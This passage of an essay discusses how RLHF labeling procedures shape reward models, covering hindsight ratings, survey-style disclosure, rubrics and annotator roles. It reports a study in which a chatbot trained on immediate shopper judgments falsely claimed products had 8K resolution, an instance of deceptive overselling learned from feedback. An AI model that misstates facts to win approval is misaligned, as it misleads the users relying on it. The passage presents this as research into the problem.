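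The main drawback of matching the labeling procedure to the use is that it reproduces the user's blind spots. If a patient would believe a fluent falsehood, an annotator who reads as the patient does will rate it highly. The match is also never complete, because users rarely score anything from 1 to 7. And a patient uses the answer over time. She may read it tonight, repeat it to her sister tomorrow and see a doctor next week, and her opinion of it could change each time.

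### Judging after people know more

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an AI model soon after it happens, and again when an email on the same topic suggests they may have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 conversations, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 31. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

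The changes were mixed, so a reward model might learn a different ranking from the later ratings than from the earlier ones. However, nobody in the study rated a conversation twice without an email in between, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changes. Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for five tests. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not claim that the later rating is the correct one.

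*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a task with a known goal. A shopper asks a chatbot about products whose features only the chatbot can see, then decides whether to buy one. The researchers trained one chatbot on judgments made right after that decision, and another on judgments made after the shopper had learned something about how the purchase turned out. During training, a larger language model played the shopper. Afterward, 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots and were assigned a requirement, such as 8K resolution.

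| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row gives −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for meeting the requirement at the lowest price. People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. In one published example, the first chatbot falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the second admitted that none did.

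Liang and colleagues explain that a shopper's immediate judgment depends on the outcome they expect, which the chatbot's answer has shaped. In their method, a simulator that has not seen the answer generates the outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling a product. Immediate judgment gives optimistic claims a bonus (g_f in the earlier notation) that disappears once the shopper knows the truth.

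This is a good reason to use hindsight when people will later find out that a claim was false. It is weaker evidence about how frank to be with a patient, because the researchers had told the shoppers what to want.

Hindsight can also mislead when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose that 5% of spots like this one turn out to be cancer, and that a new answer tells every patient there is nothing to worry about. Of 100 patients who judge it after their diagnosis, 95 may prefer it to the frank answer because it turned out to be right, while the other 5, who lost valuable time, prefer the frank answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score the false reassurance higher by log(95/5), or about 2.9. As in the Pell Grant example, the model gives each choice the same weight, however much the person has at stake. A developer could avoid this by showing each annotator the full range of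 outcomes, including the five late diagnoses.

People can also judge more carefully without knowing the outcome. Wu recommends, among other things, having annotators state their criteria before they choose. An annotator would then decide how much frankness matters before she reads the answers, so she couldn't invent a criterion afterwards to fit her choice. But she would also commit to her criteria before seeing considerations that emerge only when she compares the answers.

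Deliberation can change opinions in a consistent direction. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people gave their views on three policies before and after a process that included group discussion. Average opinion moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements but hardly moved on public broadcasting. The direction was the same in all three versions of the process, so how people prepared may not have mattered much. The paper does not treat the change as an improvement in itself, since it could reflect either careful thought or steering by the AI.

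In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider informed preferences only a partial solution. If a patient changes her mind because she has learned a fact, there is more reason to follow her later view. But people's preferences also change when they adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up new values, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. A patient who has lived with a diagnosis for a year may want more frankness than she did on the first night, but she needed the answer that night.

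### Reporting the procedure as a survey would

Another approach is for developers to stop claiming that the labels show what people want in general, and to report exactly how they collected them. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example on whether a question measures what it is supposed to and whose views the answers represent. They conclude from OpenAI's public documents since 2017 that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

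*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of a 2023 paper, already asked developers to disclose some details of large training runs. Survey researchers have since begun to work on training data collection themselves. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught a course on it, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, at the conference of AAPOR, the American association of opinion researchers.

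A developer could report the labeling format, the instructions, the treatment of ties and the reasons for excluding annotators, just as a pollster reports the wording of a question and who answered it. The developer might then make a narrower claim, for instance that screened annotators chose the cautious answer over the frank one 62% of the time when they saw both. That claim would remain true even if the frank answer got higher scores when each was rated separately. If the developer also had people judge a sample under a second procedure, readers could see how much the result depends on the procedure.

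*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that the researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments, and that they tested reward models only on choices marked "much better" because people had repeated too few of their "slightly better" choices. Readers can therefore tell that the test results apply to clear preferences and not to close calls.

Disclosure does not change the reward model, though. The developer still has to train on one ranking or the other, and a patient who gets the cautious answer is unlikely to have read the documentation.

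### Judging answers against a stated standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators usually aren't reporting their own preferences. The annotator judging the lung-scan answers has no scan of her own, so she judges whether each answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it is helpful, truthful and harmless. On this view, the real target is a standard that a model can learn from her labels. The standard should suit the system's role, such as that of a good assistant, and the people the system affects should negotiate it. They still accept a single reward score for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another.

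*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the point that RLHF aligns models with standards for a particular context. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that the standards of a role may sometimes override what people prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike, which is a reason to ask people about each separately.

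A standard makes some artifacts easy to identify. For example, if the standard requires an answer about a scan to give the right odds of cancer, an annotator who accepts the wrong odds has made a mistake, whatever the labeling format. No annotator is needed when a program can apply the standard.

Most standards also include something that a person has to judge, and the format can affect that judgment. Suppose a developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, that gives up to 3 points for medical facts and up to 2 for tact. The frank answer may seem tactful enough alone but harsh next to the cautious one, as in these invented scores:

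| | Frank answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, in either format | 3 | 2 |
| Tact, judged alone | 1 | 1 |
| Tact, judged side by side | 0 | 2 |
| **Total, judged alone** | **4** | **3** |
| **Total, judged side by side** | **3** | **4** |

The rubric has not removed the reversal, but it limits the size of the effect. Tact can put either answer ahead by at most 2 points, so a lead of more than 2 on the facts would hold under any change of format, but here the lead is only 1. The developer could make the ranking more stable by giving facts more points, but then tact would count for less only because it is harder to measure.

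Researchers who train models on written principles face the same difficulty when they check the results. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) used a language model as the judge and tested it against 162 human annotators, who received the same evaluation prompt and, like the judge, compared answers in pairs. Agreement between the judge and the annotators would show that they apply the principles similarly when comparing answers, but not that either would rank the answers the same way when judging them one at a time.

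### What are the labels for?

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the *extension* model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for. In the *evidence* model, they help the developer find out something independent of the developer, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the *authority* model, they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

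The examples in this table are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to the labeling procedure.

| Role of the label | Example | What an effect of the procedure would be |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | An error if annotators depart from what the developer would have chosen |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | An error that known answers can reveal |
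| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A source of uncertainty about the community's view, with no answer key |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Part of the rules for making the decision, which have to be fair |

InstructGPT is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When formats produce conflicting answers, a developer working this way can pick the one she would defend. Her judgment may also depend on the format, but the standard is hers to decide. She can't then claim that the model learned what people in general want. Coyne calls such a claim misattribution and warns that it can make a company seem less responsible for its system than it is.

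Whether a label is a mistake can depend on the annotator's role. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they believed their responses would shape a learning system. Our annotator might prefer to receive the frank answer but choose the cautious one because she thinks AI models should be careful with patients. Telling her about the training spoiled the label if the developer wanted evidence of what readers like, but she needed that information if her role was to decide how the system should behave.

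Coyne therefore recommends splitting a judgment into parts and using a separate labeling procedure for each. For the lung-scan answers, doctors could check the odds, a representative group of patients could judge how frank to be, and the developer could choose the tone. Coyne acknowledges that the developer would still have to decide how much each part counts, but replies that every reward model already contains such weights, usually without anyone having chosen them openly.

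### Does choosing the procedure mean choosing the result?

The choice of procedure affects which answer wins only for pairs that people rank differently under different procedures. A developer who knows that side-by-side comparison favors caution can use it to produce a cautious model without writing "be cautious" in the guidelines. Judging a sample of pairs under every procedure the developer considers acceptable would show how often the choice matters.

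Where the choice of procedure matters, the developer can ask whether the reason for it would still hold if the procedure favored the other answer. "Patients will see only one answer" is a reason to score answers separately, whichever answer that favors. "Comparing answers gives us a model that is less likely to get us sued" is a reason to compare them only because of which answer wins. Avoiding lawsuits may be a legitimate aim, but then the developer should put caution into the written standard, where other people can see it and object. Committing to a procedure before collecting the labels also helps, although an experienced developer can often guess which answers a format will favor.

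Who may make the choice depends on the question. Coyne thinks developers have a strong claim to decide matters of style, since the product and its reputation are theirs. On political controversies, where reasonable people persistently disagree, he favors binding input from the public. Hired annotators would have the authority to provide that input only if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne notes that such agreements are seldom explicit.

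A majority of such a group should not always win either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, which a reward model trained on equally weighted labels would not give them.

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by written principles, which the developer usually chooses. In the collective version, a representative outside group chooses the principles instead of labeling individual answers. Someone still has to select the group and decide how to question it, and those choices may affect which principles it adopts. Elections have the same problem, since different voting rules can produce different winners from the same voters. People can still accept the result if they agreed to the rules before they knew who would win.

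For some questions, the developer doesn't have to choose one answer for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should recognize when a choice is hard, help the person understand it, and leave the decision to them. An AI model could ask the patient whether she wants to know the odds of cancer before giving them. The wording of that question would sway some patients, but each would decide only for herself and could change her mind in the next message.
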